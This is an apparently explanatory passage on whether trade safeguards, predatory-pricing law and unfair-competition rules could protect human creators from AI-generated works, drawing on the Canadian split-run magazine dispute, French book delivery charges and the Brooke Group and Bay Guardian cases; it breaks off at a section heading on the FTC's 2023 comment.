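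Some critics doubt that services need a safeguard, since countries can already leave sensitive sectors out of their commitments, regulate them or rely on exceptions in GATS. Chen replies that technological neutrality brings AI into commitments that countries made before it existed, and that the exceptions were not written to deal with job losses. This reply is persuasive for a country that has already opened a sector, but less so for one that has made no commitment on it.

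The injury test is a larger problem for creators. Job losses are a suitable measure of injury at call centres and translation agencies, but most people who sell through stock libraries or publish their own novels are not employees, so they lose royalties instead. A safeguard for them would need to count falls in self-employed income, and an authority would then have to separate the effect of AI from that of ordinary competition between creators. The studies of images, music and books show how difficult that is.

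It would also be hard to decide which AI to restrict. An illustrator may use a generator for a background and draw the figures by hand, while the same subscription could entirely replace someone else's work. A rule against "automation" would have to depend on how people used the tool, which officials cannot observe at the border. A border measure would also not affect domestic uploaders who used domestic generators, and they could take over the sales that foreign AI works lost, leaving human creators no better off.

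The proposal also removes limits that keep safeguards from becoming general protection. A government could claim potential job losses in half its economy and restrict imports across all of it. Chen's time limits would reduce that risk but not answer the economic objection to duties. According to Jose, some economic studies find that duties on digital imports raise costs for consumers and for the businesses that use them, and that consumption taxes raise money more efficiently. A tax on AI services, with the proceeds going to creators, could reach both foreign and domestic suppliers. Chen considers domestic taxes, welfare and retraining necessary but not sufficient, because most countries import their AI and have few other ways to respond to a sudden shock.

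The safeguard needs broad agreement among WTO members, including the countries that export AI. Members have failed to agree on an ordinary safeguard for services in three decades of talks, and in 2026 they could not agree on how long to extend a moratorium that most of them wanted to keep. A country that acted alone would risk retaliation. The United States has used or threatened trade measures against countries that tax digital services.

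## What happened when governments shielded magazines and bookshops from cheaper rivals?

Canada and France each tried to protect a cultural trade from sellers with much lower costs. Canada put a heavy tax on one kind of American magazine in 1995 and lost at the WTO in 1997. France set a minimum charge for delivering books in 2023, and its highest administrative court upheld the charge in May 2026. Neither dispute involved AI, but both governments had to decide what they could lawfully do about competitors who could afford to charge very little.

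### Canada's split-run magazines

A split-run magazine carries the same articles in two or more countries but different advertisements in each. The publisher pays the writers and photographers once. If American readers and advertisers have already covered that cost, the publisher only has to recover the cost of printing and distributing the Canadian edition, and can sell advertising in it at prices that a purely Canadian magazine cannot match.

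In 1965 Canada banned imports of split-run editions, which are versions of foreign magazines that carry advertisements aimed at the local market. Its tax law also discouraged Canadian firms from advertising in foreign magazines by not letting them deduct the cost. Ordinary American magazines could still enter freely, and foreign titles made up about 81 percent of newsstand circulation in the 1990s. The ban therefore protected Canadian publishers' advertising income more than their readership.

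In 1993 Time Warner found a way around Canada's restrictions on importing magazines. It prepared the pages of a Canadian edition of *Sports Illustrated* in New York and sent them by satellite to its printing plant near Toronto, so that no magazine crossed the border (Scow, 1998, *The Sports Illustrated Canada Controversy*). A full-page advertisement in that edition cost $6,250, compared with $25,400 in *Maclean's*, the leading Canadian magazine.

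Those prices are not adjusted for how many readers each magazine had. In *Bill C-55 and International Trade Law*, Naqvi finds little evidence that split-run magazines generally undercut their rivals. *Time Canada*, an older split-run, told a parliamentary committee that its rates were 9 percent higher than those of *Maclean's* and other major news magazines, though it had an interest in the bill the committee was considering.

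Canadian magazine publishers had little room to absorb a loss. Advertising brought in 64 percent of their revenue, and their pre-tax profits in 1991 were only 2 percent of revenue. Their trade association estimated that losing 3 percent of advertising to American magazines would wipe out the industry's profits. That loss would equal about 1.9 percent of revenue, so the estimate is right if publishers could not cut costs. Publishers also feared that less advertising would pay for fewer articles, which would attract fewer readers and then even less advertising.

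In December 1995 Canada imposed a tax of 80 percent on the value of the advertisements in each split-run issue. Time Warner would have owed $5,000 on a $6,250 page of advertising in the Canadian edition of *Sports Illustrated*. To keep $6,250 after tax, it would have had to charge $31,250, more than *Maclean's* charged. Time Warner stopped publishing the edition.

Canada exempted older split-runs such as *Time Canada* from the tax, up to the number of issues they had published in the year before 26 March 1993. *Sports Illustrated Canada* first went on sale ten days after that date. The tax also led *Harrowsmith Country Life*, a Canadian-owned magazine, to give up its American edition, because sharing articles between the two editions made it a split-run.

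### How the WTO judged the measures

The United States took the dispute to the WTO in 1996. The North American trade agreement of the time exempted cultural products, but GATT has no such exemption apart from a rule on film quotas. A WTO panel found that the import ban broke GATT, and Canada did not appeal that finding. It did appeal on the tax, arguing that the tax applied to advertising, a service, and that Canada had made no commitments on advertising under the services treaty, GATS.

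The WTO Appellate Body rejected this defence in *Canada – Certain Measures Concerning Periodicals* (1997). It reasoned that a magazine's articles and advertisements may each resemble services, but together they form a physical product. Canada charged the tax on each issue, and the publisher, distributor, printer or wholesaler had to pay it, not the advertiser. GATT and GATS also apply side by side, so Canada's freedom on services did not release it from its obligations on goods. A government that taxed AI picture files might have a better defence, because a file has no physical form.

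The panel had also found that split-runs and Canadian magazines could be like products, which a country may not tax differently according to origin. It based this on a comparison of two editions of *Harrowsmith Country Life*. The Appellate Body reversed the finding because both editions in the panel's example were imported and could not have been on sale in Canada at the same time. The Appellate Body could not decide the question itself because the panel had not examined the evidence about real magazines.

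Canada still lost, because GATT has a second, broader rule. A tax breaks it if the imported and domestic products are "directly competitive or substitutable", the country taxes them differently, and it does so in a way that protects domestic production. Canada argued that readers wanted Canadian content and would not accept American articles instead, but its own task force had called American magazines a close substitute. Canada also pointed out that market shares had hardly changed in 30 years. The Appellate Body dismissed this because Canada had been protecting the market all that time. The Appellate Body did not treat all magazines as competitors, since a news magazine competes with other news magazines but not with one about chess.

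This broader rule makes it harder to tax foreign AI works. Goldberg and Lam found that buyers readily choose AI pictures over photographs, which helps creators show harm. The same evidence would also help the exporting country show that the pictures and photographs compete directly, which would make a tax designed to favour domestic producers unlawful.

Canada also lost the dispute over postage. Its post office delivered eligible Canadian magazines for as little as 7.6 cents a copy and charged 43.6 cents for foreign ones, with the government covering part of the cost. GATT allows governments to subsidize domestic producers without subsidizing foreign ones. The Appellate Body held that this covers payments out of government revenue but not cheaper postage, which it treated like a lower tax on domestic products.

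### Schwanen's question about dumping

Schwanen (1998), a policy analyst at a Canadian think tank, asked in *The Summer of Our (Canadian) Content* whether American magazines were "dumping" advertising on Canada with predatory intent. The test would be whether they charged advertisers less in Canada than in similar-sized markets in the United States. Anti-dumping law uses much the same comparison but does not require intent. Schwanen left the question to Canada's Competition Bureau.

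A low price alone would not have shown that *Sports Illustrated* was competing unfairly. The magazine could make money on a cheap advertising page as long as the price covered the extra costs of the Canadian edition, so it did not need to drive out *Maclean's* and then raise its prices. Schwanen argued that unless publishers were willing to claim that the competition was unfair, the question was how far Canada should support magazines that would not survive even in a fair market.

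Schwanen did not think keeping split-runs out was justified, because it invited American retaliation against other industries and did more for publishers' market share than for culture. Experts expected split-runs to enlarge the advertising market but take income from the big Canadian consumer magazines. They thought small niche magazines, which depend less on advertising, might survive easily. Similarly, when AI pictures entered the stock-image marketplace, total sales rose but human artists sold less.

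Schwanen preferred subsidies and tax relief. The government could buy rights to cheap postage and auction them to publishers, who would bid only for as many copies as they expected to sell. It could also let advertisers deduct more than they spent on advertising in Canadian magazines, or pay publishers according to their number of readers. In each case readers or advertisers would decide where the money went, so officials would have little influence over what magazines printed. Schwanen rejected a tax on all magazines to pay for the subsidy because it would discourage reading.

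### The 1999 settlement

In October 1998 Canada proposed a new law, Bill C-55, and later that month repealed the condemned measures. The bill made it an offence for foreign publishers to sell Canadian advertisers space aimed at Canadian readers, with fines of up to $250,000 for companies. The government hoped that a rule about selling advertising would count as a rule about services. Naqvi argues that the bill would still have broken GATT, because the publishers used magazines to deliver the advertising.

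Before anyone could test this at the WTO, the two governments reached a deal in May 1999. After a three-year transition, American publishers could sell up to 18 percent of their advertising space to Canadian advertisers without paying for any Canadian articles, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Magazine Deal Between Canada US*. To sell more, they had to produce Canadian content, as the Government of Canada's *Amendments to Bill C-55* (1999) explains. Canada also planned aid for its own magazines but had not yet settled the amount.

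The Government of Canada's *Regulations Defining Certain Expressions for the Purpose of Section 21.1* (1999) outlasted the dispute and were still in force in March 2026. The deal limited split-runs, so it did not test the forecasts that they would take a third or more of Canadian magazines' advertising. The industry's later performance therefore cannot show whether it would have collapsed without protection.

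### Fixed book prices in France

Under a French law of 1981, the publisher or importer of a book sets its retail price, and shops may charge no more than 5 percent below it. A large chain cannot undercut a small bookshop by more than that on a bestseller, so shops compete mainly on range, advice and location. Online sellers also competed on delivery.

In 2014 France banned free delivery and the 5 percent discount on books sent to buyers. Amazon and its French rival Fnac responded by charging one cent for delivery. A report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, found that the ban had only a moderate effect on buyers and did not stop the growth of online sales. A 2021 law therefore set a minimum delivery charge. Since October 2023 retailers have had to charge at least €3 to deliver new books worth less than €35, and at least one cent for those worth €35 or more. Buyers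 can still collect books from a bookshop for free.

A novel with a fixed price of €20 costs between €19 and €20 in a shop. Online, it cost €20.01 with delivery under the 2014 law and now costs €23. A small bookshop that posts the novel still loses money on delivery. In 2023 it paid about €7.04 before tax to send a parcel of one or two books, according to the government's evaluation, published on the official information site Vie publique. The €3 delivery charge therefore does more to bring buyers into shops than to help small shops sell online.

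Amazon tried to offer free collection at 2,500 pick-up points, including automated lockers. In May 2025 France's official book mediator found that free delivery to lockers broke the law. Coral's summary of the opinion, *Avis du médiateur du livre 27 mai 2025 sur les casiers automatisés* (2025), describes the law as a ban on "dumping" in delivery charges. The word has its everyday sense here, since nobody was comparing Amazon's charges in France with its charges in another country.

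### What the courts decided about the delivery charge

Amazon challenged the charge before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how to apply European law. As in the Canadian case, the EU court first had to decide whether the measure concerned goods or services. In *Amazon EU Sàrl v Ministre de la Culture* (2025), it chose goods, because the charge raises the total price of a book. It then ruled that the charge amounts to a restriction on imports, because it is more likely to affect sellers in other EU countries, who find it harder than French sellers to deliver to French bookshops. The court left open whether France could justify the restriction.

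EU law allows restrictions that serve cultural policy if they are suitable for their purpose and go no further than necessary. In 2009 the EU court accepted that protecting books as cultural goods could meet this test. The Star's *Amazon tells EU court French book delivery fee is protectionist* (2025) reports that the European Commission's lawyer told the court that France's fee aimed to change competition to Amazon's detriment, and doubted that the country's 3,300 independent bookshops needed protection.

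In *Société Amazon EU* (2026), the Conseil d'État upheld the charge. Relying partly on the government's October 2025 evaluation, it concluded that the charge had helped preserve a dense network of bookshops and had made online bookselling more diverse. It found that cheaper postage for independent bookshops would cost public money and be less effective.

The evidence for these effects is weaker than the court suggested. The evaluation estimated what would have happened without the charge by using statistical models to forecast sales from earlier years, allowing for events such as the 2020 lockdowns. This method cannot separate the effects of the charge from those of anything else that changed in late 2023. The court also found that people on low incomes or far from towns continued to buy a growing share of their books from the dominant online sellers. It took this as a sign that the charge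 had not cut them off from books, but it also means they often pay the extra cost.

Amazon argued that the charge was unnecessary because bookshops' share of sales had been stable since 2002. The court replied that France had so many bookshops because the state had supported them for decades. That may be true, but this reasoning makes it hard to prove such a policy unnecessary, because the government can credit its support if the shops do well and call for more if they do badly.

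### What carries over to AI content

| | Split-run magazines | Online bookselling in France | AI pictures, songs and books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large costs already sunk | Articles and photographs | Warehouses and websites | Training the generator |
| Cost of one more copy | Printing and distribution | Buying and posting a book | Close to zero |
| Border | Between Canada and the US | Partly, as Amazon also ships from other EU countries | Often none |
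| Price gap | Large, at least for *Sports Illustrated* | Only on delivery | Often none on platforms with uniform pricing |
| Sellers | A few publishers | A few large retailers and many bookshops | Thousands of uploaders |

AI-generated pictures most resemble Time Warner's magazines in their costs. A tool provider that has trained its model can sell one more picture cheaply, just as Time Warner could print one more magazine cheaply. But Time Warner both paid the initial cost and sold the advertising, whereas with AI the tool provider pays for training and an uploader usually sells the picture. A tax on the tool provider would also affect people who use the generator for other purposes, and a tax on uploaders would have to cover thousands of them.

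*Sports Illustrated* easily got around Canada's import ban by sending pages to a Canadian printer instead of shipping magazines across the border. An AI firm does not even need a local printer, because local uploaders make the pictures.

A fixed book price would not help much either. It gives each title the same price in every shop, but an uploader could still price an AI novel at €1 while a publisher charges €20 for a human-written one. Even a single price for all works would not be enough, since the stock-image marketplace already had one and sales of human-made pictures still fell.

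Subsidies fit the problem better, because they can support human creators without requiring officials to identify a foreign seller or an unfair price. For goods, GATT allows a government to fund them with taxes that treat domestic and imported products alike. But it is hard to decide who qualifies. Schwanen suggested defining a Canadian magazine by its readers, for example by requiring that 90 percent of its circulation be in Canada and that no magazine sold abroad carry largely the same content. An AI-generated magazine could pass that test. A payment per reader would also reward AI works unless officials could tell them from human works, and on a streaming service it would give fraudsters another reason to use bots.

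Subsidies can also miss the people they are meant for. France taxes books at a reduced VAT rate of 5.5 percent, which costs the state about €600 million. According to a report by the French Sénat, half of the benefit goes to the tenth of the population with the highest incomes. A similar tax cut for human-made works would help buyers first, and creators would gain only if it let them sell more work or charge more for it.

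## Is it predatory pricing?

France passed a law to protect its bookshops. Creators without such a law can ask whether AI firms' low prices already count as predatory pricing, which means charging below cost to drive out rivals or make them raise their prices. As in anti-dumping law, the test compares the price with the seller's own costs, so a price can be lawful even if no photographer could earn a living by charging it.

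### The US test: cheap cigarettes

US courts take their test for predatory pricing from the Supreme Court's *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (1993). Six companies dominated the American cigarette industry and had for years raised their list prices in step, twice a year. One of them, Liggett, had fallen from more than 20 percent of the market to little over 2 percent. In 1980 it introduced generic cigarettes in plain packets at a list price about 30 percent below the big brands, and by early 1984 generics had over 4 percent of the market. Brown & Williamson, which had lost a disproportionate number of customers to generics, launched its own and gave wholesalers larger rebates than Liggett did. Liggett raised its rebates too, and a price war began.

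Liggett sued, arguing that Brown & Williamson was selling generics at a loss to make Liggett raise its generic prices, so that smokers would have less reason to abandon the expensive brands. A jury awarded $49.6 million, tripled to $148.8 million, but the trial judge overturned the verdict, and the Supreme Court agreed with the judge, six to three.

The Court held that a plaintiff must prove that the defendant's price was below an appropriate measure of its costs. The plaintiff must also show a realistic chance of recoupment, meaning that the defendant could earn back its losses by later charging more than the competitive price. The plaintiff must show a "dangerous probability" of recoupment under section 2 of the Sherman Act, the federal ban on monopolization, but only a "reasonable prospect" under the Robinson-Patman Act, the price discrimination law that Liggett relied on.

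To assess recoupment, a court first asks whether the rival would give in, considering how long the losses last and how much money each side has. It then asks whether the defendant could keep prices high long enough to recover its losses with interest. If newcomers can easily enter the market, a judge can dismiss the claim without a trial.

Liggett could not show that Brown & Williamson would be able to recoup its losses. The Court accepted that a jury could find that Brown & Williamson had meant to harm competition and had sold below cost for 18 months. But generics grew to about 15 percent of the market by 1989, and there was no evidence that Brown & Williamson could have raised the price of generics above the competitive level. Because the company had only 11 to 12 percent of the market, most of the gain from higher prices would have gone to its competitors, and it needed about $9 of extra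 profit across the industry to get back each dollar it lost.

### The EU test: dominance instead of recoupment

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans firms from abusing a dominant position. The EU's Court of Justice set its test for predatory pricing in *AKZO* (1991). AKZO, a Dutch chemicals company, sold organic peroxides to plastics manufacturers. When ECS, a small British company that supplied flour mills, began selling to plastics manufacturers too, AKZO threatened to cut its prices to the mills, then did.

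Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), a dominant firm's price is predatory if it is below average variable cost, because the firm then loses money on each sale and the law assumes that its only aim is to eliminate competitors. A price above average variable cost but below average total cost, which also includes fixed costs, is predatory only if it is part of a plan to eliminate or reduce competition. Emails, meeting notes or threats to rivals can help prove such a plan. A price above average total cost cannot be predatory.

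EU law does not require proof of recoupment. France Télécom's subsidiary Wanadoo sold broadband below cost in 2001 and 2002, and France Télécom argued that the Commission had to show that the losses could be recovered. The European Court of Justice rejected this argument in *France Télécom SA v Commission of the European Communities* (2009). It reasoned that a dominant firm can strengthen its position when rivals leave, even if it never recovers its losses, and that customers then have less choice. The Commission may still consider recoupment as one factor.

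EU law requires dominance at the outset instead of recoupment. The Guidelines treat dominance as generally unlikely below a 40 percent market share, according to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Publishes Landmark Guidelines on Exclusionary Abuses by Dominant Companies* (2026). Dominance also depends on barriers to entry, so many of the facts that would defeat a US claim on recoupment could defeat an EU claim too. But once the Commission has shown dominance and a predatory price, the firm has little chance of avoiding liability. EU courts have never accepted a dominant firm's argument that its predatory pricing did not harm competition in the particular case.

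### What does a song cost to make?

Average variable cost is the sum of the costs that vary with output, divided by the number of units. Marginal cost would be a better guide to whether one more sale loses money, but it is hard to find in a company's accounts. In *Brooke Group* both sides agreed to use average variable cost, so the Supreme Court did not decide whether it was the right measure.

In 2025 the music generator Suno sold a $10 monthly subscription that allowed about 500 songs, or 2 cents a song for anyone who used the full allowance. Suno does not publish its cost per song, so the costs below are invented to show the method. Suppose a music generator charges the same price and has a million subscribers, who make an average of 100 songs a month each. Each song costs 2 cents in computing, and each subscriber costs 50 cents a month in card fees and support. For every subscriber, nine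 people use a free plan and make 30 songs a month each. The firm spent $96 million training its model, which it will use for two years, so training comes to $4 per subscriber per month.

| Costs counted | Monthly cost per subscriber | Is $10 below cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers' own songs, fees and support | $2.50 | No |
| The same, plus free users' songs | $7.90 | No |
| The same, plus training | $11.90 | Yes |

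Under the average variable cost test, the price is lawful even if the court attributes the cost of all the free songs to the subscribers. A subscriber who makes all 500 songs costs the firm $10.50 and brings in $10, but the test uses the average cost.

The result changes if training costs are included. The Guidelines allow the Commission to use long-run average incremental cost, which covers everything a firm spends on one product over the product's life. This includes money the firm spent before the low prices began and cannot recover, such as the cost of training a music model, but not the firm's general overheads. A price of $11.90 would then fall in the middle zone, where a dominant firm would break the law only if it had a plan to reduce competition.

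A plaintiff could also ask the court to assess the free plan on its own. Thirty free songs cost the company 60 cents and bring in nothing, so the price is below any measure of variable cost. The Guidelines allow the Commission to test products and groups of customers together or separately. They also suggest counting the revenue from every side of a business, as with a social network that is free to users and sells advertising. A generator's owner would reply that free accounts are how it finds subscribers, which would be more convincing if its figures showed that many people upgrade.

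### Uploaders and platforms

Under uniform pricing, uploaders to image libraries and music services set no price that a court could compare with their costs.

Self-published ebooks are different, since their authors choose the price. Suppose an uploader spends $20 on an AI novel, sells 100 copies at 99 cents and keeps 35 cents from each. The uploader earns $35, so the sales were not below cost. Even giving the book away might not be predatory, because one more copy costs the uploader almost nothing. With only ten sales, the uploader would lose money overall, but so do many people who write their own novels. In any case, an uploader with one book among thousands could not raise prices later, so a federal claim would fail on recoupment and an EU claim on dominance.

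A platform sets prices and could charge subscribers less than its service costs to run, which would directly harm rival platforms. Photographers and musicians usually complain that the platform pays them too little, and the predatory pricing test does not cover that complaint.

### Do tool providers sell at a loss?

Tool providers are the more promising target because some lose very large sums. OpenAI, which sells image generation as part of a much wider business, had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). On that measure, it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue.

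This does not prove that OpenAI sold below variable cost. The $20.9 billion includes research and the training of new models, which OpenAI would have to pay for even if its customers used the current models half as much. Its revenue would fall short of its variable costs only if those costs exceeded $10 billion, about 48 percent of the total.

OpenAI's reported third-quarter figures do not include that breakdown, but earlier ones suggest a lower share. In the first quarter, the company had revenue of $5.7 billion and a gross margin of 39 percent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, so those costs came to about $3.5 billion, leaving about $2.2 billion to cover other costs. The other costs were about $11.5 billion, including more than $2.3 billion of pay in shares,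 so OpenAI made an operating loss of $9.3 billion.

OpenAI's 2025 accounts show the same pattern. Direct costs were $7.5 billion on revenue of about $13 billion, while OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development alone, according to TechSpot. Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* puts the year's total loss at around $38.5 billion. That is more than OpenAI spent, so it must include other items, such as changes in the value of financial commitments. In the first quarter of 2026, for example, $12.4 billion of the $21.3 billion net loss came from revaluing investors' rights. Such items are unrelated to subscription prices.

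The size of a loss also depends on what a company leaves out of the calculation. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It reported an operating loss of $567 million but an adjusted operating margin of 15 percent, equivalent to a profit of about $2.5 billion.

A plaintiff might instead compare OpenAI's second and third quarters, between which its revenue rose by $3.3 billion and its adjusted costs rose by about $4.1 billion. The extra business seems to have cost more than it brought in, but this assumes that extra sales caused the whole increase in costs. If OpenAI spent much of that increase on training its next models, the comparison is weak evidence of below-cost pricing.

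A gross margin of 39 percent does not rule out that OpenAI is selling below variable cost either. The figure is an average over the whole company, so profitable business contracts could be offsetting losses on image generation. It could also be overstated if OpenAI recorded some of the computing for free users as marketing or research. Dina notes that the company has cut its prices aggressively since the first quarter, which may have reduced the margin. A court would need the costs of the particular product, and a plaintiff would probably have to sue to get them from OpenAI.

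### Who could raise prices later?

Suppose a court did count training costs and found that the music generator in the example was losing $1.90 per subscriber per month. Over two years it would lose $45.6 million. To recoup this, it would have to charge more than $11.90 a month, the price at which a firm with the same costs would break even. At $15 it would make $3.10 per subscriber per month and recover the loss in about 15 months, ignoring interest.

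That calculation assumes that no subscribers leave. If half of them moved to a competitor, the firm would spread its training costs over 500,000 people, at $8 each. Its monthly cost per subscriber would rise to $15.90, and it would lose money even at the higher price.

Several firms sell image generators, and subscribers can switch between them without losing much. Some developers also release their models openly, including Stability AI, which published the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, and the developers of the music model ACE-Step, which came out in 2025. Anyone with a suitable computer can run a downloaded copy, and the developer cannot take it back or raise its price. Open models therefore limit what tool providers can charge, though less so if they are worse or harder to use than paid tools.

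OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers are also in a price war, according to The Decoder. OpenAI fell behind Anthropic in quarterly revenue for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, though the two companies count some sales differently. Price cuts by a company trying to catch up look more like competition than a first step toward monopoly.

Recoupment could become easier. OpenAI held more than $73 billion in cash and securities in the spring, so it could outlast a small rival in a long price war. Copyright could also make entry harder. In late 2025 Universal Music settled its lawsuit against the music generator Udio, and Warner Music settled with Suno, in deals that included licences. If every developer needed such licences, few new firms could afford to enter, and the owners of open music models might face lawsuits. Two or three licensed firms could then raise prices together without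 an explicit agreement. In *Brooke Group*, the US Supreme Court accepted that recoupment can happen this way but called it the least likely route.

Photographers might instead argue that a tool provider prices low to drive them out of business and will charge more for pictures once they have gone. This is less far-fetched than it sounds, because photographers who leave the business might be slow to return. But the firm would also have to eliminate rival image generators, since buyers facing a higher price could switch to one of those.

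That obstacle remains under EU law, because the tool provider must be dominant in some market. The law can cover predatory prices in a neighbouring market where the firm is not dominant, as when AKZO cut its prices to flour mills to protect its business in plastics. The Guidelines mention closely linked markets with many of the same customers and competitors. A company that dominated chatbots and sold pictures below cost might have many of the same customers in both markets, but the comparison with AKZO is weak because the photographers it competed with do not sell chatbots.

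### California and the free newspapers

Some US states have laws against selling below cost that can be far easier to use than the federal test. California's Unfair Practices Act forbids businesses to sell an article or product below cost, or give it away, "for the purpose of injuring competitors or destroying competition" (quoted in The UCL Practitioner's *New Unfair Practices Act decision*, 2010). The California Court of Appeal's *Bay Guardian Co. v. New Times Media LLC* (2010) shows how much difference this makes.

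The *Bay Guardian* and *SF Weekly* were free weekly newspapers in San Francisco that earned almost all their revenue from advertising. New Times, a newspaper company, bought *SF Weekly* in 1995. According to evidence at the trial, its executive editor told staff that he wanted *SF Weekly* to be "the only game in town" and to put the *Guardian* out of business. Sales staff learned that they could sell ads below cost to win an advertiser and that New Times would cover the losses. They offered the *Guardian*'s advertisers the discount for a 52-week booking even if they booked only one week.

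From 2001 to 2007, *SF Weekly*'s rates were at least 20 percent below the *Guardian*'s. The *Guardian*'s expert calculated that an inch of display advertising cost *SF Weekly* $21 to $29 to provide, and *SF Weekly* sold it for well below that. *SF Weekly* planned to raise its rates slowly once it had enough advertisers, but the *Guardian* did not have to prove that this would work. The court held that the Act does not require recoupment because it focuses on the seller's purpose rather than the effect on competition.

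The jury awarded $6.3 million. The trial judge proposed tripling the part that covered one year of losses, for a total of $15.6 million, according to The UCL Practitioner's *SF Weekly penalty could rise to $15.6 million* (2008). The appeal court put the verdict at about $16 million and upheld the judgment, except against a sister newspaper. Constantine Cannon's *Stop The Presses!* (2010) gives the figure as $21 million by November 2010, when California's Supreme Court declined to review the case. Interest and legal costs may explain the difference.

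This was a huge award for two newspapers that each earned only about $4.5 million from advertising in 2007, according to Morgan Lewis' *Competitive Hyperbole Leads to Treble Damages* (2010). The law firm also notes that the *Guardian*'s advertising revenue rose for the first six years of the alleged scheme. It fell only after the dot-com crash, when Craigslist and other websites were also taking advertisers. The court still found enough evidence of damage despite this mixture of causes. Creators face a similar problem in showing how much of their loss comes from AI.

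| | US federal law | EU law | California's Unfair Practices Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market power | Monopoly or a dangerous probability of one (Sherman Act) | Dominance | Not required |
| Cost | An appropriate measure, often average variable cost | Average variable cost, or average total cost if there is a plan to reduce competition | Average total cost |
| Recoupment | Required | Not required | Not required |
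| Purpose | Not enough by itself | Decisive only between the two cost measures | Required |

### Could a creator use the California law?

California's cost rule would help creators because it uses average total cost, which would include research and training. The Act also covers giving products away, which might include free accounts. It is not limited to physical goods, as the *Guardian* case concerned advertising space. A photographer could argue that an image generator competes directly with stock libraries for customers who need a picture.

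The photographer would still need to prove the cost of the product concerned. In the California Court of Appeal's *San Francisco Print Media Co. v. The Hearst Corp.*, the *San Francisco Examiner* accused the *Chronicle* of selling advertising below cost. The case never reached a jury because the trial court excluded the *Examiner*'s expert evidence on costs and the *Examiner* had chosen not to rely on individual sales. OpenAI's company-wide loss would be even weaker evidence of the cost of a picture.

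Purpose is harder to prove. In the California Supreme Court's *Cel-Tech Communications, Inc. v. Los Angeles Cellular Telephone Co.* (1999), a mobile network sold phones below cost to attract subscribers to its phone service. Shops that could sell phones but not the service could not match its prices. The court held that the Act requires a desire to injure competitors, and that knowing they will suffer is not enough. A tool provider that gives away pictures to attract subscribers is in much the same position. It may know that illustrators will lose work without wanting them to.

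The Act helps plaintiffs by letting a court infer the purpose from below-cost sales that harm a competitor. The defendant can respond with another reason for the price. Mondaq's *California Continues to March to a Different Drummer* advises companies to record such reasons, such as matching a competitor's prices. An AI company in a price war would have plenty of evidence that it was matching prices. Creators would probably need evidence like the *SF Weekly* staff meeting, such as an internal plan to price illustrators out of business.

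### Should the test be looser?

The Supreme Court defended its strict test in *Brooke Group* partly by arguing that fear of lawsuits would discourage firms from cutting prices, which is also a reason for the antitrust injury rule. It added that predatory schemes are rare and seldom succeed, and that when they fail, customers have had a period of low prices and pay nothing extra later. Wright (2010), in *State Antitrust Law in Action*, applies the same reasoning to the *Bay Guardian* case, which he sums up as "No recoupment, no market power, no harm to competition, no problem."

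Hemphill and Weiser argue in *Beyond Brooke Group* that courts could take predation more seriously without abandoning the framework. They point out that the Court adopted it without hearing both sides argue its merits. They also treat the Court's remarks about how implausible predation is as dicta, meaning comments that did not decide the case. Plaintiffs have some freedom to choose a measure of cost, including incremental cost. In the music example, choosing incremental cost could bring in the cost of training and put an otherwise lawful $10 price below cost.

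This proposal would help a small AI company that a larger one was trying to ruin, but it would do less for a musician, who would still have to show a chance of recoupment and an antitrust injury. The strict test makes more sense for AI generators than for many other products while prices are falling and there are many rivals. The test would be harder to defend if the industry shrank to a few firms and open models fell far behind, because the other firms might be gone by the time a plaintiff could prove recoupment. The EU rule allows earlier action but risks punishing some price cuts that would never have led to higher prices.

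The economist Aaron Edlin proposed a more radical change in 2002. He argued that a price can harm competition even when it is above cost. A monopolist may charge high prices for years, cut them when a newcomer arrives, and raise them again once the newcomer leaves. Other firms learn not to enter, so customers pay the high price most of the time. Edlin suggested that if a newcomer enters with prices well below the monopolist's, say by 20 percent, the monopolist should not be allowed to cut its prices substantially for 12 to 18 months. Courts applying this rule would not have to measure costs.

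The rule could stop a dominant AI company from driving out a lower-priced newcomer. But it restrains established sellers, which in the market for pictures, songs and books are the human creators and their publishers. They are not monopolists, so the rule would not apply to them. If it did, it would stop them from cutting their prices to match the AI works.

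## Is it unfair competition?

Unlike anti-dumping and predatory pricing rules, which compare a seller's price with a benchmark, unfair competition law concerns how a business behaves. A creator could use it against an ordinary uploader as well as a large tool provider.

Creators make three complaints about AI works. The simplest is deception, as when an uploader sells a generated song under a real singer's name. The second is free-riding, which means profiting from someone else's effort without paying for it, for example by training a generator on an illustrator's drawings. The third is that uploaders publish so many works that human work sells less, even if they label their works honestly and imitate nobody in particular. Courts readily act against deception. They act against free-riding in some countries and under narrow conditions, and have almost never treated volume alone as unfair.

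### Section 5 of the FTC Act

The broadest American rule is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" and "unfair methods of competition". Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce it, so a photographer can complain to the agency but cannot sue under it.

A practice is unfair to consumers if it causes them substantial injury, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Cluttered search results injure buyers, but the studies of stock images and ebooks suggest buyers gained overall. A photographer's lost sales do not count as an injury to consumers.

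The test for an unfair method of competition is looser. *Generative AI* (Stout, Sperry and Ramakrishnan) explains that Congress meant section 5 to reach further than the antitrust statutes. Under a 2022 policy statement, the FTC asks whether conduct is "coercive, exploitative, collusive, abusive, deceptive, predatory" or something similar, and whether it tends to harm competitive conditions. Strong evidence on one point can make up for weak evidence on the other, and the agency need not prove actual harm. The statement was still in effect in April 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Section 5 of the FTC Act* (2026). The policy statement covers only what a business does, not features of a market such as high concentration. Thousands of unconnected people uploading pictures look more like such a feature than like one firm's method of competition.

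### The FTC's 2023 comment and its critics

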